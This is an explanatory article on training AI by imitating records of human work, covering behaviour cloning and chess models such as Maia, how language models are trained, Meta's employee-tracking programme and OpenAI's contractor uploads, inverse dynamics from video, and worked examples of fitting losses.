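# Training AI on records of human work: datasets, match metrics and discriminator tests

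## What training on records of human actions means

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a skill from examples of people using it. The examples can be a driver's steering, a chess player's moves, a fund manager's trades or an analyst's reports. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it, and training adjusts the model until its output in that situation is close to the person's. The method is most appealing for tasks that people can do but cannot write down how to do well. ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, copied human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a score, as Sun and van der Schaar explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

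### From a chess move to a policy

Chess yields unusually clean records. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), whose *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced a family of chess models called Maia, took theirs from Lichess, a free online chess site where people had already played more than a billion games. The site stores each position, the move that followed, the time left on the clock and both players' ratings. (A rating is a single number for playing strength; the Lichess average was then about 1525.)

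One such record might show a player rated 1500, with four minutes left, retreating her queen after a bishop attacks it. The board, the clock and the ratings are the situation, the retreat is the action, and the player is the demonstrator.

Most of the literature uses the term "expert" instead of "demonstrator". Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the expert as one or more proficient agents whose behaviour the learner copies, and the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds the assumption that the expert acts optimally. 1500-rated players do not act optimally, and a model of them that never blundered would be inaccurate. The assumption matters when the goal is to train a strong player, but the training procedure works just as well without it.

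A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in a situation, written π(*a* | *s*) for action *a* in situation *s*. In chess it spreads 100% of probability over the legal moves. Behaviour cloning means training a policy by ordinary supervised learning on records, and Sun and van der Schaar write its objective as

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

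where *D* is the set of records. In words: out of all the policies the model could represent, pick the one that gives the highest average log-probability to what the demonstrators did. If the policy gave the queen's retreat a probability of 0.2, training pushes that number up, and does the same for every other record. The logarithm makes confident misses expensive. A probability of 0.5 on the human's move contributes about −0.7 to the average, and a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6.

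That formula does not include who won the game. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the lack of an explicit reward model as the defining trait of behaviour cloning, which maps situations directly to actions.

A model may fit its training records well only because it has memorised them, so researchers test it on held-out data, which are records kept out of training. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a successor to Maia trained on 169 million games from January 2013 to November 2023. The training set excludes December 2019, the month used to test both models. Many players also know their opening moves by heart, which can distort a test, so the original Maia team discarded the first ten half-moves of every test game.

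In reinforcement learning, the policy acts without a demonstrator to copy, a scoring rule assigns a reward to the result, and training raises the probability of the actions that earned higher rewards. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, learned this way from games against itself, as did its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero. Maia has the same type of neural network as AlphaZero but was trained on human games instead of self-play. It also omits the look-ahead search that makes AlphaZero strong, because even a little search lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

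*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised training of one network design on two sets of chess games. Training it on Lichess games to predict people's moves produced Maia-3. Training it on Leela's self-play games to play well added more than 100 rating points to Leela's strength. Whether a model imitates people therefore depends on whose actions serve as the training targets, not on the network design or the use of supervised training.

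### Three questions about the result

Researchers can evaluate a trained policy with a match rate, a discriminator test and a task score. The match rate is the share of held-out records in which the model chooses the action the human took. In a discriminator test, a person or a classifier examines unlabelled output and tries to tell the model's from a human's. A task score, such as games won or returns earned, measures how good the output is, regardless of who produced it.

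The Maia experiments show that a stronger chess program can be worse at matching human moves. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine far stronger than any human, chose the human's move in 33 to 41% of test positions. Leela reached 46% at best. The Maia models, which are much weaker players than either, peaked between 50.8% and 52.9%.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that weakening the chess engine Stockfish, by limiting how far ahead it could search, did not make it better at predicting the moves of weak human players. The weakened versions lost more games, but for almost every level of human skill, the strongest version they tried predicted moves best. Matching a person's results is therefore poor evidence that a system makes similar decisions.

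A model trained to copy people can also perform at a different level from theirs. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) notes that Maia1, a bot trained on players rated around 1100, had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. This is one bot's rating on one day in one format, but a gap of nearly 400 points is hard to attribute to noise.

The match rate has since risen slightly, with Maia-3 predicting 57.1% of human moves on a standard test set of fast games. That test set and Maia-3's training data both leave out the positions after a player first drops below thirty seconds on the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) included those positions and compared Maia-3 with a newer model that takes the clock into account. The newer model's match rate was 1.34 percentage points higher overall and 4.92 points higher when time was critically short. A match rate therefore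 depends partly on which situations the testers choose to include.

The match rate also measures only the choice of move. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses it as the main measure of its model, Allie, but also trains Allie to imitate human thinking time and resignation. Its authors knew of no earlier engine that did this. Even if a bot predicted every move correctly, an opponent would recognize it as a bot within a game if it replied in a tenth of a second and played on when hopelessly lost.

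Individual style is harder to capture and measure. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training of Maia-2 on individual players' games raised mean accuracy by only 0.5%, and treats move accuracy as a limited measure of style. That may be right, but the gain would also be small if the extra training had captured little style.

Match rate compares individual choices, a discriminator can compare whole patterns of behaviour, and a task score measures only success at the task, so a policy can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose that in some position 60% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, and that only C wins. A policy that always plays A matches people 60% of the time and never wins, and anyone who watches it play the position repeatedly will notice that it never varies. A policy that plays A, B and C in human proportions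 is indistinguishable from the population in this position, but it wins only 10% of the time. Its match rate is also lower, at 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), because it often picks B when the human picked A, for example. A policy that always plays C wins every time and matches people 10% of the time.

### Imitation under other names

Few people describe their work as imitation learning, and most of them study robots, vehicles or games. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2016) argued that many other systems also learn by imitation. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the photographs, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He considered imitation already a dominant way of training models, with reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions, though he noted that a then-recent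 Go program had learned by copying experts.

If *s* is a photograph and *a* is the labeller's word "cat", the behaviour-cloning formula is the usual objective for training an image classifier, but people interpret the score differently. A test of an image classifier treats the labeller's answer as the truth, so accuracy is both the match rate and the task score. The difference between the two goes unnoticed while the labellers are right, but when a labeller mistakes a fox for a dog, a classifier that correctly answers "fox" is marked wrong. The Maia researchers had to separate the two measures because chess has an independent standard. An engine can show that a human's move was bad, but Maia should still predict that move.

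Christiano granted that imitation is not necessarily a useful way to think about labelling. He was interested in control. He expected that as systems that copy people scaled up, the techniques might stop working and developers would then replace or augment them, but he did not expect the systems to become dangerous.

### Imitation in current language models

Language models have since taken the second of those approaches. Sun and van der Schaar describe them in the terms of imitation learning: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the language model is the policy. After "The color of the sky", the policy picks "is", then "blue", and each choice becomes part of the next situation.

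The first stage, pretraining, trains the model to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Where a person wrote the text, this is behaviour cloning with the writer as demonstrator, although the writer did not intend it as a demonstration and the record holds only the finished words. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, continues training on chosen examples of the behaviour the developer wants. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models, says this stage "is imitation" because, for each example, training raises the probability of the token the expert wrote.

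Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main kinds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. People still supply data for the first kind by judging the model's answers, but they don't have to demonstrate better ones.

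DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the second kind in its barest form. An experimental model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning on human solutions. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and a program gave each a reward *r* for a correct result and the required format. Training then used each answer's standing within its group:

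$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and only correctness counts (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, whether or not any person would have written them. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

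R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can work without human worked solutions, but not without any human records, because the model had already been pretrained. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek reintroduced fine-tuning, starting with several thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* gives a practical reason to put some imitation first. The paper's search agent produced nothing well-formed enough to grade until fine-tuning had taught it the format.

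Reports from 2026 describe the same broad order. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning followed by a last step of reinforcement learning against programmatic checks. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole sequence for a fully open Swiss model: pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and finally training on preferences between answers. Commercial developers publish less, but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prose, code and synthetic text, along with the prompts and preference data the company used in reinforcement learning.

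Fine-tuning still trains a model to copy examples, but often no person wrote them. The reasoning traces in Apertus 1.5's fine-tuning data, for instance, come from other language models. Some were taken from public datasets of such output, and the team generated the rest by running four models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls training on another model's outputs distillation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the word more narrowly, for a student model that learns the teacher's full set of probabilities and not just its chosen action. Under either definition, a close match between such a model and its training data is evidence that it resembles another model, and only indirect evidence that it resembles people.

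Reinforcement learning can also train a model to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model predicts the next segment of an existing document and is rewarded for how well its prediction matches the actual segment. The model learns from its own attempts, as R1-Zero did, but where a person wrote the document, the reward is for matching what that person wrote.

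## Turning recorded work into a dataset

Chess researchers rarely have to record games themselves, because a site like Lichess has to track every move to run a game. Office work is recorded less completely. When an accounts clerk pays an invoice, her employer keeps the invoice and a record of the payment, but probably no record of the supplier history she looked up, the amount she mistyped and corrected, or the question she asked a colleague. A team that wants to train a model to pay invoices has to decide what to log before she starts, because extra training can't recover information that was never logged.

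### Whom to record

Behaviour cloning fits whoever is in the log, in proportion to how often they appear there. Say that person *i* supplied a share *w<sub>i</sub>(s)* of the records for situation *s* and follows the policy π<sub>i</sub>. A model that fits the pooled records perfectly, but cannot tell who is acting, learns the weighted average

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Suppose one clerk queries every invoice that lacks an order number, while another pays them all. If the dataset has 900 records of such invoices from the first clerk and 100 from the second, the model queries them 90% of the time, which neither clerk does. The team can limit how many records each person contributes, or include information about the person in the description of the situation, as chess records do with players' ratings.

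Recording only the best clerk would give the model better habits to copy, but the log would cover only the invoices she handles. If her manager sends her the difficult ones because she is good, the log will contain few routine invoices.

### What counts as one action

The most detailed recordings sample the keyboard and mouse many times a second. A policy trained on them could in principle operate any program that a person can, but most of the samples contain no action. If the logger takes 20 samples a second and a clerk presses a key or clicks once every two seconds, 39 samples in 40 are empty, and a model that never acts matches her 97.5% of the time. This is the majority baseline, the match rate of always guessing the most common action, and a match rate of 98% would barely beat it. Logging only the moments when she acts avoids this problem, but her timing is lost unless the team stores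 it separately.

Recording fine-grained actions also produces long sequences. If a payment takes 20 clicks and the model matches each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it reproduces the whole sequence only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Many mismatches may be harmless, since a keyboard shortcut and a menu can have the same effect.

A coarser unit is the decision to pay, query or reject an invoice. Each invoice then gives one record, and the match rate is easy to interpret. But the model no longer learns to operate the software, and someone has to write the rule that turns clicks into decisions. They have to decide, for example, whether a clerk who opens a payment, leaves it for an hour and closes it has rejected the invoice.

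The coarsest unit is the finished document. An analyst's report that took three working days gives one record, while a keystroke log of the same work might give 40,000. Two competent analysts will almost never write the same report word for word, so exact match is a useless metric for whole documents.

### How much of the situation to keep

The log should record what the person could see at the time. Teams often find it easier to rebuild the situation later from a company database, but this can add information the person never had. For example, a supplier's page might show a fraud warning that someone added a month after the clerk paid. Worse, the invoice's status field might already read "paid", so the model could get a perfect match rate just by using that field.

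Screenshots avoid that problem because they record the screen as it was, but they take up far more storage and capture whatever else was open. One screenshot is rarely enough, because the clerk also remembers things like the email she read ten minutes ago. The log must include earlier screens for the model to have the same information.

### Keeping test records out of training

When work logs are split into training and test data, each session should, at a minimum, go entirely into one set or the other. Picking test records at random is usually wrong because two screenshots taken a second apart are nearly identical. A random split will put one in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model that has memorised the session can score well on the test without having learned the job.

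The right way to split the records into training and test sets depends on what the model is for. To find out whether it can predict what the same clerks will do next month, the team trains it on records up to a certain date and tests it on later ones. If the question is whether it would suit a different office, the team trains it on some people's records and tests it on other people's.

Maia-2's training data include games from the four years after its test month. Chess players' habits probably change slowly enough for this to be harmless. Doing the same with stock trades would be harmful, because the later records reveal which way prices moved.

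Splitting the data by person can still leak test text into training. Two clerks who email each other both have the thread on their screens, so the same text can appear in training under one name and in the test under the other. Keeping each thread or project on one side of the split prevents this. If the model being trained is a language model, its pretraining data may also have contained the test document, and no split of the new records can undo that. Records made after the pretraining data were collected are safer.

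### Recording the process: Meta's programme

Process records hold the steps of the work, including screens, clicks and corrections, while product records hold only the request and what the worker delivered.

In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a tool for collecting process records from its US employees' work computers. The tool recorded mouse movements, click locations and keystrokes, and took periodic screenshots for context, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. It covered contingent workers as well as full-time staff, and ran in approved programs that included Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code.

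Meta said it wanted to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. A spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* said the company's models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. In its announcement to staff, Meta said models were already good at research and coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

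The tool logged more than that purpose suggests. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May, based on internal documents, that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages sent to US staff, wherever the sender was. Some employees complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

One employee analysed the tool's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and colleagues replicated her analysis. She reported that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software, which gave it access to code changes, web addresses visited and anything staff copied and pasted, and that it stored this material unencrypted. She thought such a log could be used to train a model to choose the right menu item and the next step, as well as to click. Meta's spokesperson, Dave Arnold, called her conclusions "fundamentally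 inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about her claims.

Arnold also said that the tool's focus was on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. The two are hard to separate in training data. A click's coordinates are useless for training without a record of what was at that point on the screen, so even training a model to use menus requires some screen content.

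Staff objected from the first day. They worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told them they could not opt out on a work laptop. By early June a petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures, according to a BBC figure cited by Quartz (2026).

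Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, then told employees in a memo that they could pause the tool for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also apply for a full exemption, but The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that he gave no criteria for approval. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*, citing The Information, says that only some remote workers could apply. heise online's *After protests* describes employees who had already avoided tracking by repeatedly ignoring the consent prompt or disabling the tool in their device settings.

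Meta had assured staff that only a few engineers could see the raw data. In late June, one of its engineers found that people across the company could open it, including private conversations. Meta shut the programme down within hours, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, citing Business Insider.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta says it has not cancelled the programme and that taking part would be optional if it resumed.

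It is unclear whether any model learned from the data. In July a Meta manager said the company had not used it to train its latest models, while Bosworth told a staff meeting it had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if researchers had tried the data in experiments but kept it out of those models. Meta has not explained the discrepancy, so there is no public evidence from the programme of how well such logs work as training data.

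### Collecting the product: OpenAI's request to contractors

OpenAI has asked for finished work instead. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a WIRED investigation into a project that OpenAI ran with Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data. The two companies asked contractors to upload work they had done in current or previous jobs. Each submission paired a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the file the contractor had produced in response, which could be a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository. OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days.

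Accounts differ on why OpenAI wants contractors' files. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the files would help to train and evaluate models. The only purpose given in the internal OpenAI document it quotes is measuring how well models perform on the tasks, and Abdullahi likewise describes a human baseline for comparison. OpenAI could do both, but it would need separate files for each, because a model that has trained on a contractor's spreadsheet can't be fairly tested on producing a similar one.

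An email requesting a slide deck and the finished deck don't show most of the work in between, such as which sources the contractor opened, which figures she checked and what she discarded after the first draft. A model trained on the pair can learn what a good deck looks like, but it has to work out how to make one on its own. Records of the process would show the method, but they would also include so much incidental clicking that the important steps may be hard to find.

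Product records exist for work that people finished years ago, whereas a logger can only record work from the day someone installs it. They are also easier to evaluate, because a reviewer can compare the contractor's deck with the model's without considering how either was made. Their main bias comes from contractors choosing what to upload, since few are likely to pick a report that their manager sent back.

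### Inferring the actions from video

The internet has many videos of people using computers. These are process records with the actions missing. A viewer can see a menu open, but the file has no record of the click or its position. Inverse dynamics fills in the missing actions in four steps.

1. A small group of people do the task with a logger running, which produces screens paired with the true actions.
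2. The team trains an inverse dynamics model on these records. The model receives the screens before and after each action and predicts the action that came between them.
3. The team runs the model over a large collection of unlabelled video and stores its prediction for every step.
4. The team trains a policy on the newly labelled video by behaviour cloning, and this time the model sees only the screens up to the present.

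The approach works because the inverse dynamics model has a much easier job than the policy. Writing *o<sub>t</sub>* for the screen at step *t*, the two models estimate

$$\underbrace{p(a_t \mid o_t,\, o_{t+1})}_{\text{inverse dynamics}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)}_{\text{policy}}$$

If a menu is closed in one screen and open in the next, with the pointer resting on it, the person almost certainly clicked it. An inverse dynamics model can infer that click without information about what the person wanted. A policy has to predict the click before it happens, so it has to learn why somebody would open that menu. A small labelled set can therefore be enough to train the inverse dynamics model, even when it is far too small to train a policy.

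OpenAI demonstrated this at scale in 2022 with Video PreTraining, which used the building game Minecraft. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while their key presses and mouse movements were logged. OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings and used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video. The model could use frames from well before and after each action, and it identified about 90% of key presses correctly. After further training with reinforcement learning, the policy trained on the labelled video sometimes made a diamond pickaxe. This takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions at the policy's rate of 20 per second.

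A more recent framework, Watch & Learn, applies inverse dynamics to ordinary software. It turned internet videos of people using computers into more than 53,000 trajectories, each a sequence of screens and actions for one task. Watch & Learn used the trajectories both as worked examples in a model's prompt and as data for supervised training.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software, the trajectories improved both general-purpose models and models built for computer use. On WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, Watch & Learn had the best result in the narrow category of models with about 7 billion parameters and at most 15 steps per task. These results show that actions inferred from video are accurate enough to help a model finish tasks. Both benchmarks score only the tasks, so they don't measure how closely the model resembles the people in the videos.

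Inverse dynamics can only recover actions that leave a visible trace. Copying text with a keyboard shortcut changes nothing on the screen, so the model can't detect the copy until the text appears somewhere else. Keyboard shortcuts were one of the two skills Meta named when it announced MCI, and they are hard to see on video, which is one reason a company might log its staff's actions directly. People who post tutorials are also unusual demonstrators, since many of them rehearse the task first and cut out their mistakes.

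### What the log leaves out, and what it adds

An inferred action is at least a guess about something that happened on the screen. The clerk may also act on information that never reached it. Imagine that she pays 90% of disputed invoices when the supplier has phoned to explain, and 10% when nobody has phoned. If *h* is the hidden fact and *o* is what the log contains, a model that fits the log perfectly learns

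$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_h P(h \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, h)$$

If suppliers phone to explain half of these invoices, the clerk pays 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of them. The model's match rate on them cannot rise above 50%, however long the log, though someone who knew about the calls could reach 90%. The clerk will look inconsistent when she isn't. In use, the model would also pay half of the invoices nobody had explained, five times as many as she would.

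Records can include every fact about a case and still omit the reason for the decision. The clerk may reject large invoices from new suppliers because they are large or because the suppliers are new. If size and newness always occur together in the log, both explanations fit equally well, and the records do not determine what the model will do with a large invoice from an old supplier. A short note from the clerk would help, although people do not always explain their past decisions accurately.

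Teams often delete failed attempts before training, and that changes the policy in a predictable way. If they keep only the records that ended in success, a perfect fit becomes

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a')}$$

Suppose a clerk looks for missing order numbers 100 times, searching her email 80 times and the archive 20 times. If the email search works a quarter of the time and the archive search works half the time, a log filtered to keep only successful searches holds 20 email searches and 10 archive searches. A model trained on that log will search the archive 33% of the time instead of the clerk's 20%.

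Filtering the records improves the dataset for a team that wants invoices paid, but it is an error if the team wants to predict what the clerk will do. Chess researchers who leave out hurried moves face a similar choice. Filtering also removes most examples of people noticing and fixing a mistake, which a model needs once it starts making mistakes of its own.

Filling gaps in a record can be worse than leaving them. Suppose a stock controller's log shows 1,000 boxes on Monday and 1,600 on Thursday, with no counts in between, and someone fills in 1,200 for Tuesday and 1,400 for Wednesday. A model asked on Wednesday how many boxes will arrive next can extend the rise of 200 a day, answer 200 and score a perfect match. But the controller ordered all 600 boxes for Tuesday, so the 200 it matched was invented. The model could predict that number only because the filled values were calculated from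 Thursday's count. Investment funds' published holdings also have gaps that people may be tempted to fill this way.

OpenAI allowed its contractors to submit fabricated examples if they realistically showed how someone would respond at work. Such examples reflect how a contractor believes people work, which may be tidier than how they actually work. They can still be useful for training, but a team should label them and exclude them from any test of how closely a model resembles humans.

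### Consent and privacy

The simplest way to avoid missing information is to record everything, but the Meta case shows why people object to that. A log of one person's screen includes other people's messages, and those people may not have agreed to be recorded.

American employers can generally monitor staff if they give notice, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that capturing EU employees' data even indirectly could break its rules. She argued that staff wrote their messages to do their jobs, and that training an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that EU employees' data were not part of the tool's primary purpose. It also told staff that it had separated the records from their identities and so could not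 find or delete any one person's data. The GDPR requires companies to be able to do both.

When consent is missing for product records, it is often the employer's. The contractors who uploaded files to OpenAI may have made them, but their employers often own them, and sharing even a cleaned-up version could breach a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential details and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for this. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer quoted by Abdullahi, said OpenAI was taking a great risk by trusting contractors to judge what was confidential.

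Removing details also damages the record. If the clerk rejected an invoice because she recognised the supplier, deleting the supplier's name removes the reason for her decision from the training data, just as leaving the phone call unrecorded did. Opt-outs also leave gaps. If Meta brings MCI back as an optional programme, the log will cover only volunteers, and probably few of them will handle sensitive material.

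OpenAI also considered buying data from companies that had gone out of business, but dropped the idea because it was not sure it could remove all the personal information.

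## Fitting a model to the records

Behaviour cloning fits a model by minimising a loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions get closer to the records. For *N* records, each pairing a situation *s<sub>n</sub>* with a human action *a<sub>n</sub>*, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)$$

The loss is the average log-probability from the start of the report with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means that the model gave higher probabilities to what people did. Monroe and colleagues report that a small version of Maia-3 has a loss of 1.387 on human chess moves. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the humans' moves was about 25% (e<sup>−1.387</sup>).

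### One training step

Suppose an invoice has no order number, and an untrained model assigns a 70% probability to paying it, 20% to querying it and 10% to rejecting it. The clerk queried it, so the loss on this record is −log 0.2, or 1.61.

The model computes a score *z* for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

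To reduce the loss, training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each action's score. This slope is the model's probability for the action, minus 1 if the clerk took that action. Training multiplies each slope by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from the score.

| Action | Probability before | Slope | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70% | +0.7 | −0.35 | 55.6% |
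| Query | 20% | −0.8 | +0.40 | 33.6% |
| Reject | 10% | +0.1 | −0.05 | 10.7% |

The loss on this record falls to 1.09. Rejecting becomes slightly more likely even though the clerk didn't choose it, because its score falls much less than the score for paying.

In a real network, training adjusts millions of weights, and the scores for all situations depend on those same weights. A step on one invoice therefore also changes the predictions for similar invoices, which lets the model make sensible predictions about invoices that aren't in the log. Real steps are also much smaller, and each averages over many records. Monroe and colleagues trained each version of Maia-3 for a million steps.

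### The best possible fit

If the clerk pays the next invoice of this kind, training pushes the probability of paying back up. Let *q*(*a* | *s*) be the share of records for situation *s* in which people took action *a*. The average slope for each action is then π(*a* | *s*) − *q*(*a* | *s*), so the pushes cancel out when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies. Splitting the average loss for a situation into two parts confirms that this is the lowest point:

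$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)}_{\text{entropy of the human choices}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from them}}$$

The entropy depends only on the people. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals *q*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best fit therefore reproduces the frequencies of the whole group.

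Monroe and colleagues make a similar split to explain why larger versions of Maia-3 improved most at predicting strong players. Weak players' moves are easy to model but inconsistent, so most of the loss on them is entropy, which a better model can't remove. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn, so a larger model has more room to improve.

Of the two clerks described earlier, one always queried invoices without an order number and the other always paid them. The lowest possible average loss on their pooled records is 0.33, the entropy of a 90/10 split. If the model's input also identified the clerk, the loss could fall to zero, so the whole 0.33 is due to that missing information.

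A model that samples from the pooled frequencies chooses independently for each invoice. Over ten invoices, it queries all ten only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>) and almost never pays all ten. Each real clerk would have made the same decision every time, so the model has learned a mixture of the two clerks that resembles neither one's behaviour over a morning.

### Squared error and the support nobody chose

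The log loss works well for invoices and chess because the model can give every option its own probability. Other actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or a position on a drawing. For these, a simple approach is to have the model output one number and train it on squared error.

Suppose designers have to place a single support under a 10-metre beam, with a doorway below its midpoint. Half of them put the support 2 metres from the left end, and half put it at 8 metres. If the model outputs position *x*, its average squared error is

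$$\tfrac12(x-2)^2 + \tfrac12(x-8)^2 = 9 + (x-5)^2$$

The error is lowest at 5 metres, so the trained model puts the support in the doorway, where no designer put it. Placing it at 2 metres, as half the designers did, would double the error to 18. More records won't help, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, under squared error, the best prediction is the average action in a given situation.

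Averaging is harmless, even useful, when the designers all aim for the same spot and miss it by a few centimetres. Minimising squared error is equivalent to minimising log loss when actions are modelled as a bell curve of fixed width around the prediction. The support ends up in the doorway because one bell curve can't describe two separate groups of choices. The usual remedies let the model output a distribution with several peaks.

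The simplest method is to discretise the action. The team divides the beam into 20 half-metre sections and trains the model to choose a section, using the log loss. The model then gives 50% to each of the sections the designers used and almost nothing to the doorway. Discretising loses precision, and the number of options grows quickly when an action has several parts. Three coordinates with 20 sections each give 8,000 combinations. Predicting each part independently avoids that growth but can produce combinations nobody chose. If the designers always used steel for left-hand supports and concrete for right-hand ones, a quarter of the model's designs will have a steel support on the right.

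A mixture output keeps the positions continuous. The model outputs several bell curves, each with a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, a centre *μ<sub>k</sub>* and a width *σ<sub>k</sub>*, and their weighted sum gives the probability density:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\;\mathcal{N}\!\big(a;\ \mu_k(s),\ \sigma_k(s)^2\big)$$

With two curves, the best fit has one centred at 2 metres and one at 8, each with a weight of 0.5. The team has to choose the number of curves in advance. It also has to stop a curve from shrinking onto a single record, which would raise the likelihood without limit without improving the model.

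To train a diffusion model, the team adds random noise to recorded positions, and the network learns to recover the originals. To produce an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps. The network still trains on squared error, but the final position is no longer in the doorway. Suppose the recorded positions are 2 and 8 metres, on either side of the door, and a noisy position is 3 metres. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the original was about as likely to be 8 as 2, and the best guess is 4.8. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the original was almost certainly 2, so the best guess is 2. As the noise shrinks, each sample therefore settles on one side of the door or the other. The main drawback is speed, because the network runs many times for each action. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names Diffusion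 Policy, a robot-control method of this type, as one of the current behaviour-cloning methods.

Another option is to train the policy against a discriminator, which could learn to reject any design that blocks the door.

All of these remedies still fit the model to the whole group of designers. A model that designs a building one floor at a time may put the support on the left on one floor and on the right on the next, even though every designer in the log would have lined the supports up.

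### Conditioning on skill or person

A model can separate the members of a group if its input says who is acting. Maia-3 receives the ratings of both chess players. It represents a rating *k* as a blend of two lists of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The blend is 70% weak and 30% strong for a 1500-rated player, and 60% weak and 40% strong for a 2000-rated opponent. Training sets the weak and strong lists, called embeddings, along with the rest of the network. The model attaches both players' blends to its description of each of the 64 squares, so the ratings can affect how it processes every part of the board.

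The opponent's rating matters because people may play more cautiously against someone stronger. The original Maia did not account for this. It was a set of separate models, each trained on games between players in one rating band.

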